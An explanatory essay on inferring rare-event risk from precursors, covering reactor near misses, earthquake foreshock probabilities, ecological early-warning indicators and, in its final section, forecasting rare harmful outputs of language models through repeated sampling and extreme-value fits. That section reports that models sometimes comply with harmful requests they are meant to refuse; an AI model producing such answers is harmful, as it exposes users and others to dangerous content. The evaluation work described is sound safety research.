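The more recent results are reassuring on the whole. The NRC's 2020 list has no significant precursor after Davis-Besse in 2002. Wheatley and colleagues use precursors to estimate a US core damage frequency of about 6 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year from 1980 onwards, with an 80% range from 4 × 10⁻⁵ to 8 × 10⁻⁵, and attribute the improvement to the changes that followed Three Mile Island. American reactors ran for 3,440 reactor-years in that period without core damage. By the rule of three, that record alone can only bring the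 upper bound on the frequency down to 9 × 10⁻⁴, fifteen times the estimate from precursors.

So precursors let the NRC estimate accident risk much more precisely than it could from the absence of accidents, provided that its models contain the paths that could lead to one. Wheatley and colleagues report that the NRC's models did not capture 30% of the non-negligible precursors at US plants between 2000 and 2010. For those events, analysts had to extend the model before they could calculate a probability.

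## Foreshocks and the probability of a large earthquake

Reactor accidents are too rare to check a near miss's score by counting how often accidents followed similar near misses. Seismologists can do this for earthquakes, because small ones happen every day and some precede larger ones. Jones (1985), in *Foreshocks and time-dependent earthquake hazard assessment in southern California*, found that an earthquake of magnitude 3 or more in that region has a 6% chance of being followed by a larger one within five days and 10 kilometres, with a standard error of half a percentage point. Mizrahi, Dallo and colleagues (2024), in *Developing, Testing, and Communicating Earthquake Forecasts*, report that more than 10% of earthquakes of magnitude 6 or more worldwide between 1980 and 2019 were followed by a larger one within 60 days and 100 kilometres.

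An earthquake that precedes a larger one nearby is a *foreshock*. The largest in the group is the *mainshock*, and the smaller ones after it are *aftershocks*. Mizrahi and colleagues point out that seismologists can apply these labels only in hindsight, because seismologists know of no physical difference between the three. When an earthquake strikes, they can say only how often similar ones turned out to be foreshocks.

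Most of the "larger" earthquakes in such statistics are still fairly small. By Jones's count, an earthquake of magnitude 3 has less than a 1% chance of being followed by one of magnitude 5 or more. People in a city beside a dangerous fault worry about a much rarer earthquake, which may not have happened there since records began.

### The foreshock formula

Agnew and Jones (1991), in *Prediction probabilities from foreshocks*, derived the probability that a moderate earthquake near a major fault will lead to a large one on that fault. Lindh and Lim (1995), in *A Clarification, Correction, and Updating of Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Scenarios*, restate the result as

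P(large earthquake | moderate earthquake) = P(C) × P(F | C) / [P(C) × P(F | C) + P(B)]

- P(C) is the long-term probability that the large earthquake will happen in any given three days.
- P(F | C) is the share of such mainshocks that have a foreshock of the observed size in the three days before.
- P(B) is the probability of a background earthquake of that size in three days, meaning one that leads to nothing larger.

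This is Bayes' theorem again, with precursors sorted into those that lead to a mainshock and those that don't. Lindh and Lim compare it to drawing a ball from an urn in which the white balls are foreshocks and the black balls are background earthquakes.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a fault produces a large earthquake every 150 years on average and a background earthquake of magnitude 4.5 to 5.5 every ten years. To estimate the share of large earthquakes that have foreshocks, Agnew and Jones started from an earlier finding that half of Californian mainshocks of magnitude 5 or more had a foreshock of magnitude 2 or more. They assumed that foreshocks of all sizes were equally common, which implies that about 15% of mainshocks have a foreshock in any given band one magnitude unit wide.

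In 15,000 years this fault would have 100 large earthquakes. Fifteen of them would have a foreshock in the band, and there would also be 1,500 background earthquakes the same size as these foreshocks. Therefore, if an earthquake of magnitude 5 strikes today, the probability that a large one will follow within three days is 15 / 1,515, or about 1%.

Before that earthquake, the probability of a large earthquake in any three days was about 1 in 18,000, so the multiplier is roughly 180. It is this large because earthquakes in the band are rare, occurring in only one three-day period in 1,200. The multiplier would be 1,200 if every large earthquake had such a foreshock, but only 15% do. Even so, 99 in 100 such alarms would be false, because a large earthquake was so improbable beforehand. Three days without an earthquake in the band lower the estimate by only 15%, since 85% of large earthquakes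 arrive without a foreshock of that size.

The result also depends on how often earthquakes already occur on the fault. Jones (1994), in *Foreshocks, aftershocks, and earthquake probabilities*, considered the aftershocks of the large 1992 Landers earthquake in California. Aftershocks add black balls to the urn, so if they doubled the background rate in the example, the revised probability would fall to 0.5%, then rise again as the aftershocks died away. But the first mainshock may also have pushed a neighbouring fault closer to failure, which would raise P(C) and offset some of the fall.

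Parkfield, a village in central California, was a rare place where the revised probability was large. Four similar earthquakes of about magnitude 6 had struck there in the twentieth century, and at least two of them had a foreshock of about magnitude 5. About half of the magnitude 5 earthquakes since 1934 had been foreshocks. In 1987 scientists at the US Geological Survey (USGS) estimated that any earthquake of magnitude 4.5 or more in a box about 15 kilometres across had a 37% chance of being a foreshock, high enough for the state to issue a public warning. Mainshocks occurred about every 22 years, so 37% was about a thousand times the average probability of one in a three-day period.

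By 1995 the expected earthquake still hadn't come, and background earthquakes had become more frequent. Lindh and Lim lowered the long-term probability, updated the background rate and changed the assumed spread of foreshock sizes. They now estimated an 18% chance that a magnitude 5 earthquake at the most suspicious spot would be followed by the expected earthquake. The mainshock came in September 2004, without a foreshock large enough to set off the alert.

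A deeper doubt about the formula is whether being near a major fault should raise the probability at all. Agnew and Jones thought it clear that an earthquake should be more worrying beside a fault capable of a very large rupture than elsewhere, and in the formula, doubling P(C) roughly doubles the revised probability. But in *Aftershock and Foreshock Probabilities in California*, a USGS presentation, Page reports that earthquakes near major faults have been neither larger than others in the instrumental record nor more likely to be foreshocks. Large earthquakes often begin on secondary faults and spread. If she is right, the probability that a moderate earthquake will be followed by a larger one is about the same wherever it strikes. The multiplier would then be smaller on a dangerous fault, because the initial estimate there was higher.

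### How quickly the multiplier decays

The formula handles one candidate earthquake at a time, but a real sequence may include hundreds. Seismologists usually handle these with a *clustering model*, most often the epidemic-type aftershock sequence model, or ETAS. It treats every earthquake as able to trigger others, which can trigger more in turn. The expected number of earthquakes per day at time t is

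rate(t) = μ + Σ k(Mᵢ) / (t − tᵢ + c)ᵖ

The constant μ is the background rate. The sum runs over all past earthquakes, with times tᵢ and magnitudes Mᵢ, and k increases with magnitude. The denominator comes from the Omori–Utsu law, an empirical rule for how aftershock rates decline over time. Mizrahi and colleagues give p as about 1 and c as between a few seconds and a few minutes. With p equal to 1, the extra rate from one earthquake falls to a tenth of its day-one value by day 10 and a hundredth by day 100.

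Forecasters turn this rate into the probability of a large earthquake using the Gutenberg–Richter relationship, in which earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each unit increase in magnitude. An earthquake can therefore trigger a larger one, though it seldom does. Japan's official aftershock forecasts used to leave out this possibility. In 2016 a magnitude 6.5 earthquake struck Kumamoto, and a magnitude 7.3 earthquake followed 28 hours later. The Japan Meteorological Agency then stopped issuing aftershock forecasts in the first week after a mainshock.

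Page shows that clustering can change the short-term probability of a large earthquake by orders of magnitude, but that forecasts are far from precise. When a swarm of small earthquakes began in 2016 at Bombay Beach, near the southern end of the San Andreas fault, forecasts of the probability of an earthquake of magnitude 7 or more in the next seven days ranged from 0.03% to 1%. Part of this range came from uncertainty about how long the swarm would last, since swarms in that area have about a 15% chance of ending each day, whereas aftershocks fade in a regular way. The rest came from disagreement about how often earthquakes on that fault grow very large.

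After the magnitude 7.1 earthquake at Ridgecrest, California, in 2019, the first forecast put the chance that it would trigger the nearby Garlock fault at 0.65%. That forecast treated the earthquake as a single point. When modellers used the full length of the rupture, the chance rose to between 1.7% and 5.1%, depending on how far south they thought the rupture reached.

### Two advisories in Japan

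The Nankai Trough is a subduction zone off southern Japan, where one tectonic plate slides beneath another. On 8 August 2024 a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck at its western edge, and the Japan Meteorological Agency, under rules fixed beforehand, issued its first advisory that a far larger one had become more likely. *On the alert issued on 8 August 2024* (2024), an online explainer, gives the trigger for this level of alert as a magnitude of at least 7.0 but below 8.0 inside the expected source region. The alert therefore also depended on where that region's boundary was drawn. Temblor's *Japan's magnitude 7.1 shock triggers megaquake warning* reports that the government had extended its largest hypothetical rupture to the site of the 2024 earthquake only after the 2011 disaster proved much bigger than its planners had expected.

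The Japan Meteorological Agency (2024) based the raised probability on worldwide records. In those records, roughly one in several hundred earthquakes of magnitude 7.0 or more was followed within seven days by one of about magnitude 8. The agency described this as several times the normal probability for the Nankai Trough.

*Probability of the Next Megathrust Earthquake Along the Nankai Trough* (Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, 2024) put the chance of a magnitude 8 to 9 earthquake in 30 years at 70% to 80%. If the rate is constant over that time, the normal weekly probability is between 0.08% and 0.10%. If "several hundred" means 200 to 500, the raised probability is 0.2% to 0.5%, which is between 2 and 6.5 times the normal one.

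This multiplier is much smaller than the 180 in the invented example, mainly because the long-term probability of a large earthquake in the Nankai Trough was already high. The agency used the worldwide probability as its revised estimate, regardless of the local long-term probability. Agnew and Jones would have scaled it up for a fault closer to its next large earthquake. Page's findings from California support the agency's simpler approach, though they come from a different kind of fault.

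Officials asked people to stay prepared for a week. CGTN (2024) reported that the agency had seen no significant crustal movement or seismic activity as of the second-to-last day. The week ended on 15 August without a large earthquake.

The second advisory covered the coast farther north, after an earthquake of magnitude 7.5 struck off Aomori at 11:15 p.m. on 8 December 2025. The agency issued it at 2 a.m. It was the first under a scheme that began in December 2022, according to Jiji Press' *Many in Japan Urged to Stay Ready to Evacuate after Aomori Quake* (2025). The Independent reported that officials put the probability of an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more at about 1%, and that the increased risk was expected to last a week. Officials asked people to be ready to leave but did not ask them to evacuate.

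Calculating the multiplier also requires the normal weekly probability for that stretch of coast. The multiplier was 10 if that probability was about 0.1%, as at the Nankai Trough, and higher if it was lower. Assuming 0.1%, the earthquake added 0.9 percentage points to the first week's risk. Under the Omori–Utsu law with p equal to 1, it would add only about 0.15 points to the second week's risk, for a total of 0.25% and a multiplier of 2.5. By the fourth week, the multiplier would be 1.6. A one-week advisory therefore covers most of the extra risk.

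On 12 December an earthquake of magnitude 6.7 struck just east of the first. An agency official said the advisory had warned of an earthquake of at least magnitude 8, not one like this, and that the agency would not extend the advisory period, according to Adnkronos' *Tsunami Advisories Issued Briefly for Northern Japan* (2025). In a clustering model, however, the second earthquake also raises the risk. If aftershock numbers grow tenfold with each unit of magnitude, it would have nearly doubled the extra risk for the rest of that week, but added only about a quarter to the extra risk for the following week. The agency's decision looks reasonable on those figures. The advisory expired at the end of 15 December, but the government asked people the next day to stay prepared, according to Jiji Press' *Japanese Public Urged to Stay Vigilant after Quake Advisory Ends* (2025).

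As with the reactor scores, the good outcomes are almost no test of these probabilities. The chance that both weeks would pass without a large earthquake was about 99% if the true probabilities were 0.3% and 1%, and still 87% if both were ten times higher. The evidence for the agency's 2024 figure comes from hundreds of earlier cases around the world.

AFP's *Japan's 'megaquake' warning explained* (2024) quotes the earthquake scientists Bradley and Hubbard as saying that one challenge is that the risk of a second earthquake is low even when it is elevated. Italian officials got this badly wrong in 2009. Small earthquakes had been shaking L'Aquila for months when a government commission on major risks met there on 31 March. The seismologist Enzo Boschi told the meeting that a large earthquake was unlikely in the short term but that nobody could rule it out. Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy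 head of the civil protection department, told a television interviewer that there was no danger and that the situation was favourable because the tremors were releasing energy. Six days later, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed more than 300 people.

Boschi's statement was compatible with a raised but low probability, although residents could not have learned from it that the risk had risen. De Bernardinis made a different mistake. He treated the swarm as evidence of safety, when under clustering models it is evidence of danger. Even a correct forecast would have given a low probability for any particular day, and people could reasonably have stayed at home, but they would have made that choice with the right information. Italy has produced weekly earthquake forecasts since 2013, but Mizrahi and colleagues reported in 2024 that the public still could not see them.

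### How a constant background created foreshocks

Foreshocks can warn only of the mainshocks they precede, so seismologists have tried to measure what share of mainshocks have them. *Effect of Mainshock Selection, Earthquake Catalog and Definition on Foreshock Rate Estimates* (Khan, Werner and colleagues, 2025) examines why recent estimates for southern California alone range from 19% to 72%.

The 72% comes from Trugman and Ross (2019), *Pervasive Foreshock Activity Across Southern California*. They counted the earthquakes near each of 46 mainshocks of magnitude 4 or more in the weeks before it, and tested whether the count was significantly higher than the local background rate would produce. In the standard catalogue, it was for 22 of the 46 mainshocks, or 48%. In a new catalogue with many more very small earthquakes, it was for 33, or 72%. It looked as if most mainshocks gave some warning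 and seismologists had lacked the data to notice it.

The problem was the *null model*, which describes the counts expected if nothing special were happening. Trugman and Ross estimated the rate of unclustered earthquakes and assumed that counts varied around it according to a Poisson distribution. But each earthquake can trigger others, so earthquakes are not independent and their rate is not constant.

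Suppose a location usually has two small earthquakes in 20 days, but has a burst of twelve in one 20-day period out of ten. Under a Poisson distribution with a mean of 2, the probability of twelve or more is about 1 in 700,000. Using the true average of 3, which includes the bursts, raises this only to about 1 in 14,000, yet bursts occur in one period out of ten. If mainshocks struck at random times, a tenth of them would follow a burst by coincidence, and the test would classify each of those bursts as a highly significant precursor.

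Van den Ende and Ampuero (2020) reanalysed the same 46 mainshocks in *On the statistical significance of foreshock sequences in Southern California*. They simulated expected counts from the observed gaps between earthquakes, which vary much more than a Poisson process allows, and found that only 15 of the 46 mainshocks (33%) still had raised activity. According to Khan and colleagues, counts in the year before the mainshocks were also above the new threshold 16% of the time, so about half of those 15 could be coincidences. After allowing for these background fluctuations, van den Ende and Ampuero estimated that 18% of the mainshocks had raised activity that the fluctuations did not explain.

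Khan and colleagues then compared several methods on one set of 74 mainshocks. They had to choose these carefully because earlier selection rules had counted some aftershocks of a magnitude 7.2 earthquake in 2010 as mainshocks. Aftershocks have other earthquakes shortly before them, so including them inflates the share of mainshocks with foreshocks. For their preferred null model, which was the simplest, they slid a 20-day window across most of the year before each mainshock and counted the earthquakes at each position. They called the 20 days before the mainshock unusual only if their count exceeded 99% of the earlier counts. By this test, 20 of the 74 mainshocks (27%) had foreshocks.

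Most of the apparent benefit of better detection also disappeared. The enhanced catalogue that Khan and colleagues preferred lists five times as many earthquakes as the standard one, but under their preferred test the share of mainshocks with foreshocks rose only from 22% to 27%. The earlier jump from 48% to 72% came largely from a change in detection combined with a null model that was poorly suited to it.

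The choice of null model also determines how much an alarm is worth. Biondini and Gasperini (2023), in *Comparison between alarm-based and probability-based earthquake forecasting methods*, define *probability gain* as the share of target earthquakes that fall within alarms, divided by the share of space and time that the alarms cover. This is the multiplier from the first section, averaged over all alarms. Khan and colleagues calculated the time in alarm for each method by starting a 20-day alarm whenever it detected unusual activity in the year before a mainshock:

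| What starts an alarm | Share of mainshocks caught | Time in alarm | Probability gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count too high for a constant Poisson background | 51% | 31% | 1.6 |
| Any earthquake of magnitude 3 or more within 10 km | 33% | 8% | 4 |
| Count too high compared with the past year's actual counts | 24% | 3% | 8 |

The 51% is the share of mainshocks with foreshocks under that definition. The Poisson method catches the most mainshocks, but its alarms barely change the estimate because they are on almost a third of the time. The method that finds the fewest foreshocks gives the largest multiplier. All three multipliers are probably too high for real use, since Khan and colleagues looked only at places where they knew a mainshock had occurred. A working system would also raise alarms in places where none followed.

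The gain also depends on the baseline for location. In a test on Italian earthquakes from 2012 to 2021, Biondini and Gasperini raised ten-year alarms after moderate earthquakes. The alarms caught 22 of 27 target earthquakes while covering 14% of the available space and time, a gain of about 6. When they gave more weight to areas with a history of frequent earthquakes, coverage rose to 20% and the gain fell to 4, because part of the original gain came from raising alarms where earthquakes were already common.

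Ordinary foreshocks can still be useful warnings even if few foreshocks are statistically unusual. In an ETAS model, a burst of small earthquakes is normal behavior for a fault, but it still raises the probability of a large one because normal bursts sometimes grow. Seismologists disagree about whether some foreshocks contain further information that such a model does not capture. Manganiello, Herrmann and Marzocchi (2023), in *New Physical Implications From Revisiting Foreshock Activity in Southern California*, found some sequences with more foreshocks than ETAS can explain. If seismologists could recognize those sequences while they were under way, they could justify a larger multiplier than the clustering models now give.

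## Early warnings of ecological collapse

Seismologists can look up what followed thousands of small earthquakes. Ecologists have no such record, because a lake or a fishery may collapse only once in all the time anyone has been measuring it. They have looked instead for a warning sign that mathematical theory predicts before many kinds of collapse.

Some systems have a *tipping point*, a level of outside pressure beyond which their current state cannot sustain itself. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) gives the example of shallow lakes, which can stay clear and full of plants or turn cloudy with algae. Nutrients may build up with little visible effect until the water suddenly turns cloudy, and reducing them to their earlier level may not clear it again. In 2009 Marten Scheffer and colleagues argued that such a system should recover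 more and more slowly from small disturbances as it nears its tipping point. This *critical slowing down* should make the system's fluctuations larger and longer before it collapses.

### Why recovery slows

Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, use a standard equation for a system with a tipping point:

dx/dt = r − x²

Let x be the size of a fish population, measured from the midpoint between its healthy level and the level below which it dies out, and let r measure how favourable conditions are. The population stays constant at √r (the healthy level) and at −√r (the point of no return). As conditions worsen, r falls and the two levels move closer together. They meet at r = 0, and once r is negative the population shrinks whatever its starting size.

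If the population is a small distance y from its healthy level, the right-hand side becomes

r − (√r + y)² = −2√r·y − y²

The y² term is negligible, so the population closes the gap at a rate of 2√r, and its typical recovery time is 1 / (2√r). When r falls from 1 to 0.04, the recovery time rises from 0.5 to 2.5.

Weather and disease keep disturbing the population. If these shocks have a constant strength σ, the population's variance (its average squared distance from the mean) settles at σ² / (4√r). Its *autocorrelation*, the correlation between one observation and the next, is e^(−2√r·Δ), where Δ is the time between observations. If observations are half a time unit apart, the same fall in r multiplies the variance by five and raises the autocorrelation from 0.37 to 0.82.

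An analyst with only one record usually looks for these changes in a *moving window*. With 100 weekly counts, the analyst could calculate the variance of weeks 1 to 50, then of weeks 2 to 51, and so on up to weeks 51 to 100. A statistic called Kendall's τ then measures how consistently the 51 results rise. It is the number of pairs of results that rise minus the number that fall, divided by the total number of pairs. A steady rise gives 1, and no trend gives about 0.

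Neighbouring windows share 49 of their 50 weeks, so the results drift slowly and randomly, which often looks like a trend. Boettiger and Hastings show a simulated population whose autocorrelation rose with a τ of 0.7 even though conditions were stable. The usual significance test for τ assumes independent results, so it will find a "significant" trend in almost any long enough record. Seismologists made a similar mistake when they compared foreshocks with a constant background.

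### Histories chosen because they ended in collapse

Ecologists often test early warning indicators, such as rising variance and autocorrelation, on historical collapses. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated a population that dies out if it falls below a threshold. They kept its conditions constant, so no tipping point was approaching and every collapse happened by chance. Of 1,000 simulated populations, 266 collapsed (elsewhere, the preprint gives the number of runs as 20,000). Boettiger and Hastings took the 500 observations before each collapse and calculated the variance and autocorrelation in a window half that long. Both indicators were more likely to rise in these histories than in a random sample of runs from the same model.

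A stable population tends to return to its healthy level, so it can reach the threshold only through a quick run of losses. Inside the window, that run looks like a large and persistent fluctuation. Cutting the run from the record would remove the bias, but an analyst would first need to know the healthy level, which may itself be changing in a real population.

Boettiger and Hastings do not count these signals as correct, even though the populations did collapse. They argue that a collapse was still unlikely at the time of the forecast, because the population still had a strong tendency to recover. I think they are right about what the indicators are supposed to detect, though a population close to its threshold is certainly in more danger than one at its normal size. A manager could see that danger by counting the fish, whereas rising variance and autocorrelation are supposed to reveal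 a weakening ability to recover, and here that ability never changed.

The *prosecutor's fallacy* is confusing the probability of A given B with the probability of B given A. In a 1968 case, a prosecution expert told a California court that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching a description of the culprit. The state's Supreme Court reversed the conviction, because even if very few innocent people would match the description, a person who matches may still be innocent. Ecologists make the same mistake if they find rising variance before most known lake collapses and conclude that a lake with rising variance will probably collapse. They have estimated P(signal | collapse), but a lake manager needs P(collapse | signal), which also depends on how rare collapses are and how often stable lakes show the signal. In the simulations, chance alone can also make the signal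 more common before collapses, so even a high P(signal | collapse) can overstate the evidence for an approaching tipping point.

### Misses and false alarms

In their paper on the limits to detection, Boettiger and Hastings estimated how often stable systems would raise the alarm. They used three records:

- 40 observations of a simulated population whose environment steadily worsened
- 16 observations of water fleas in a laboratory tank, which experimenters were pushing towards a crash
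- 121 observations from an Antarctic ice core, leading up to the end of an ice age

They fitted two models to each record, one of a stable system and one slowly nearing a tipping point, and simulated 500 new records from each fitted model. They then tested how well two indicators distinguished the two sets of simulations. The first was the trend in variance, measured by τ. The second compared the likelihoods of the two models to show how much better the tipping-point model fits the data.

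An indicator raises an alarm when it passes some threshold. A lower threshold catches more of the systems nearing a tipping point but also raises more false alarms. A *receiver operating characteristic curve*, or ROC curve, plots one rate against the other for every possible threshold. These are two points from each curve:

| Record | Indicator | Stable systems flagged when it catches 90% of the others | Approaching collapses caught when it flags 5% of stable systems |
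|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | Variance trend | 49% | 25% |
| Simulated population | Model comparison | 55% | 61% |
| Water fleas | Variance trend | 81% | 5.0% |
| Water fleas | Model comparison | 35% | 34% |
| Ice core | Variance trend | 93% | 5.4% |
| Ice core | Model comparison | 0% | 100% |

The 49% and 55% in the first two rows are the shares of stable systems that were flagged, not the shares of alarms that were false. The share of alarms that are false is much higher if few systems are near a tipping point. Suppose that 10 lakes in 1,000 are near one, and that the variance trend works as well on real lakes as on the simulated population. At the looser threshold, it flags 9 of those 10 lakes and 485 of the 990 stable ones. An alarm therefore raises the estimated probability that a lake is near a tipping point from 1% to only 1.8%.

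At the stricter threshold, an alarm from the same indicator raises the estimate to 4.8%, and one from the model comparison raises it to 11%. But the absence of an alarm is then weaker evidence against collapse. With the variance trend, the absence of an alarm lowers the estimate to 0.2% at the looser threshold but only to 0.8% at the stricter one. Someone who wants reassurance should therefore choose a looser threshold than someone who wants a convincing alarm, and both should state their threshold when they quote a multiplier.

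Boettiger and Hastings call this a best case because they simulated the data from the same kinds of model that the indicators assume. The perfect score for the ice core means that the two fitted models are easy to tell apart, but it doesn't show that the method could forecast the end of an ice age, and researchers picked this record because they knew the ice age had ended.

### Nine lakes and ten beehives

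In *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) tested the indicators on long plankton records from nine lakes, including stable ones. They first identified which abrupt changes looked like tipping points. Only four of the 18 communities (plant and animal plankton in each lake) met their criteria. This left 44 time series from communities approaching a tipping point and 242 from communities that were not. Many of these series track different plankton in the same lake, so they amount to far fewer than 286 independent tests.

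The best method combined several species and used an *expanding window*, which keeps all the old data as new data arrive. It classified 59% of monthly series and 71% of yearly series correctly, but the 95% ranges for both figures included 50%, the score for guessing. Moving windows on single yearly series classified 29% correctly. Even these results somewhat overstate the methods' accuracy, because O'Brien and colleagues had chosen the data processing that worked best on the lakes that did change.

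They also tried EWSNet, a machine-learning model trained to recognise tipping points. One version flagged 92% of the monthly series that were heading for a transition, but also 80% of the others. The likelihood ratio is 1.15, so an alarm from this version is almost no evidence of a coming transition. Another version flagged 12% of the series heading for a transition and 23% of the others, so its alarms were, if anything, evidence against one.

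Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, studied ten honey bee colonies in northern Italy. Five went untreated for a parasitic mite, and four of those collapsed. The other five received treatment and survived. Bees keep a healthy hive near 35 °C in summer, so Proverbio and colleagues used temperature, recorded every 20 minutes from August to November 2018, as a stand-in for colony health. They scored each indicator by the area under its ROC curve, which is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing:

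| Indicator | Daily averages | 20-minute readings |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Rising autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

The plain average did best, as one might expect if a weakening colony simply gets colder. But ten hives is a very small sample. If each hive counts as one independent case, chance alone would typically move a useless indicator's score by about 0.2 in either direction. The study is good evidence against a highly reliable indicator, but it can't rule out a modestly useful one.

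Proverbio and colleagues also looked for the best threshold for the trend in mean temperature, and dated a warning from when the trend stayed above that threshold for at least five days. With daily averages, all six surviving hives triggered a warning, but only two of the four that collapsed did. With 20-minute readings, all ten hives triggered one. A warning that every hive triggers has a multiplier of exactly 1. Its timing could still carry information, but the dates overlapped heavily, from 24 August to 23 October for the hives that collapsed and from 15 September to 23 October for the survivors.

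The theory may still be correct for bees. Proverbio and colleagues simulated a colony model that slows down before collapse. Variance and autocorrelation gave a statistically significant warning only after about 1,600 days of data, and one year of data was not enough at any sampling rate. A colony infested with mites can collapse within one or two years, so the warning would usually come too late.

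### Other reasons for the indicators to rise

The indicators can easily rise when no collapse is approaching. In the formulas for the fish population, the variance is proportional to σ², so if more erratic weather raises σ² fivefold, the variance grows as much as it did when r fell from 1 to 0.04. The autocorrelation stays at 0.37 in that case, so it is worth checking both. But if the disturbances last longer, for example because cold spells persist for weeks, the autocorrelation will rise too, even though the population recovers as quickly as before. Proverbio and colleagues found such persistent disturbances in nearly all of their hives, well before the autumn drop in temperature.

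A drifting environment can raise both variance and autocorrelation at once. In autumn, for example, all the hives cooled, including the healthy ones. If the healthy level starts to move halfway through the record and shifts by about 3.5 standard deviations over the length of a window, the drift adds as much variance as the ordinary fluctuations, so the variance doubles. The drift also makes neighbouring observations more alike, which raises the autocorrelation from 0.37 to about 0.68.

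Analysts usually try to subtract the trend and the seasons first, just as anyone looking for a trend break in AI test scores has to decide what the trend was. But O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing seasons can produce false signals when plankton counts stay close to zero, and Boettiger and Hastings point out that filling gaps by interpolation adds autocorrelation. In the 20-minute hive data, some sudden changes in the indicators coincided with work on the sensors at the end of September. Similar changes in detection affected the reactor and earthquake counts.

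### Where the indicators have worked

*Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems* (Dakos, Boulton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed applications across these fields and found that most indicators performed well in the majority of case studies. However, O'Brien and colleagues note that earlier tests had looked almost exclusively at systems that did change. Such tests can show that a signal often comes before a transition, but not how often it appears without one.

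Experiments provide stronger evidence because the researchers decide which systems to push towards collapse and can keep others as controls. Boettiger and Hastings cite successful experiments on laboratory populations and on a whole lake. Warnings have sometimes appeared in real monitoring data too. In the Central Baltic Sea, *Early Detection of Ecosystem Regime Shifts* found clear warnings before a major shift with some indicators and weak or no warnings with others. The paper recommends using several methods together, which is sensible as long as analysts count the false alarms of the whole set. If any one of ten indicators can trigger the alarm, there will be more false alarms in stable systems.

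*Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) describes the core cases in which the theory works, where a real tipping point causes a rapid shift and recovery slows measurably beforehand. In practice, pressure must also build slowly compared with the system's recovery time, and someone must measure the right variable frequently over a long enough period. A sudden shock or an unlucky run of random fluctuations can cause a collapse without recovery slowing first.

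In some systems, variance and autocorrelation fall before a shift instead of rising. *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (Titus and Gelbaum, 2019) describes systems where this happens because the range of safe states narrows while the pull back towards the centre gets stronger. A manager who knows that a system works this way can watch for a fall, but one who doesn't know, and treats both rises and falls as warnings, will be alarmed most of the time and can justify only a small multiplier.

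Slowing down can also be invisible in the measured variable. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that when a system has many interacting parts, stable fluctuations in some of them can hide the slowing in others, and concludes that the absence of a clear signal should not count as evidence that a system is far from a tipping point. A missing signal must still lower the risk estimate slightly, but for a lake with a short record and one measured variable, the reduction may be too small to matter.

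## Forecasting rare model behaviour from small tests

An AI developer can put the same query to a model ten thousand times before releasing it, but users may then send it billions of queries. If 1,000 test queries produce no harmful answer, then by the rule of three the failure rate is below 0.3% with 95% confidence, which still allows up to three million failures in a billion queries. Even a much larger test can miss rare failures. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of one prompt in a hundred million that gets a chat model to comply with a request it should refuse. A developer who tried a million prompts would most likely find no such prompt, but ten billion prompts from users would include about a hundred.

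*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to learn more from a small test. The method measures how close each query came to producing a harmful answer, rather than only whether it did, and extrapolates from the queries that came closest.

### How close a query came

A language model generates text partly at random, so the same query can get either a refusal or a harmful answer. A query's *elicitation probability* is the probability that an answer to it will show the behaviour in question.

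Many requests that a model seems to handle safely in a small test still have a small chance of getting a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak (wording designed to defeat safety training). With one answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

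An automated judge decided which answers were harmful, and rare mistakes add up over 10,000 answers per request. A judge that wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000 would wrongly flag at least one answer for 63% of requests. The Olmo result suggests that this judge makes mistakes less often. Even if every Olmo flag was a mistake, the same error rate would explain flags on only about 18% of requests for the other models.

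### Fitting a line to the riskiest queries

Jones and colleagues first convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The logarithms are natural. The conversion maps probabilities between 0 and 1 onto the whole number line. For example, a probability of 0.1% has a score of −1.93, and a probability of 50% has a score of 0.37.

They then rely on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random draws. Its central theorem covers cases where the largest of n independent draws, suitably rescaled, settles into a fixed distribution as n grows. That distribution must be one of three types, whatever the draws looked like to begin with. One of the three is the Gumbel distribution, in which the probability of exceeding x is

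1 − exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/β))

The constants μ and β set its location and spread. When x is large, the inner exponential is tiny, and 1 − e^(−ε) is almost equal to ε when ε is tiny. The whole expression is then close to e^(−(x − μ)/β), and its logarithm is a straight line in x. The scores of individual queries have the same straight tail, because the chance that the largest of n scores exceeds a very high value is about n times the chance that a single score does. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then for high scores

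log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

where a is negative. Jones and colleagues expect the Gumbel type because trying more queries and keeping the riskiest resembles training a model for longer, and a model's errors shrink in a similarly regular way with more training. This is only an analogy, so the case for the straight line depends on how well it predicts.

The forecast takes four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability of each of the m test queries and convert it to a score.
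2. Take the ten highest scores, and treat the i-th highest as the score that a share i/(m + 1) of all queries would exceed.
3. Fit a straight line to those ten points by least squares, which gives a and b.
4. Extend the line to the score that one query in n exceeds, which is Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a, and convert it back to a probability.

(The formula as printed by Jones and colleagues has the wrong sign on b.)

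Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer tests 1,000 queries, and the fitted line puts one query in 100 above an elicitation probability of 0.1% and one in 1,000 above 1%. The scores are −1.93 and −1.53, so a is about −5.68 and b is about −15.58. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries raises the highest expected score by 0.41:

| Number of queries | Score of the riskiest | Its elicitation probability |
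|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.93 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | −1.53 | 1% |
| 10,000 | −1.12 | 4.6% |
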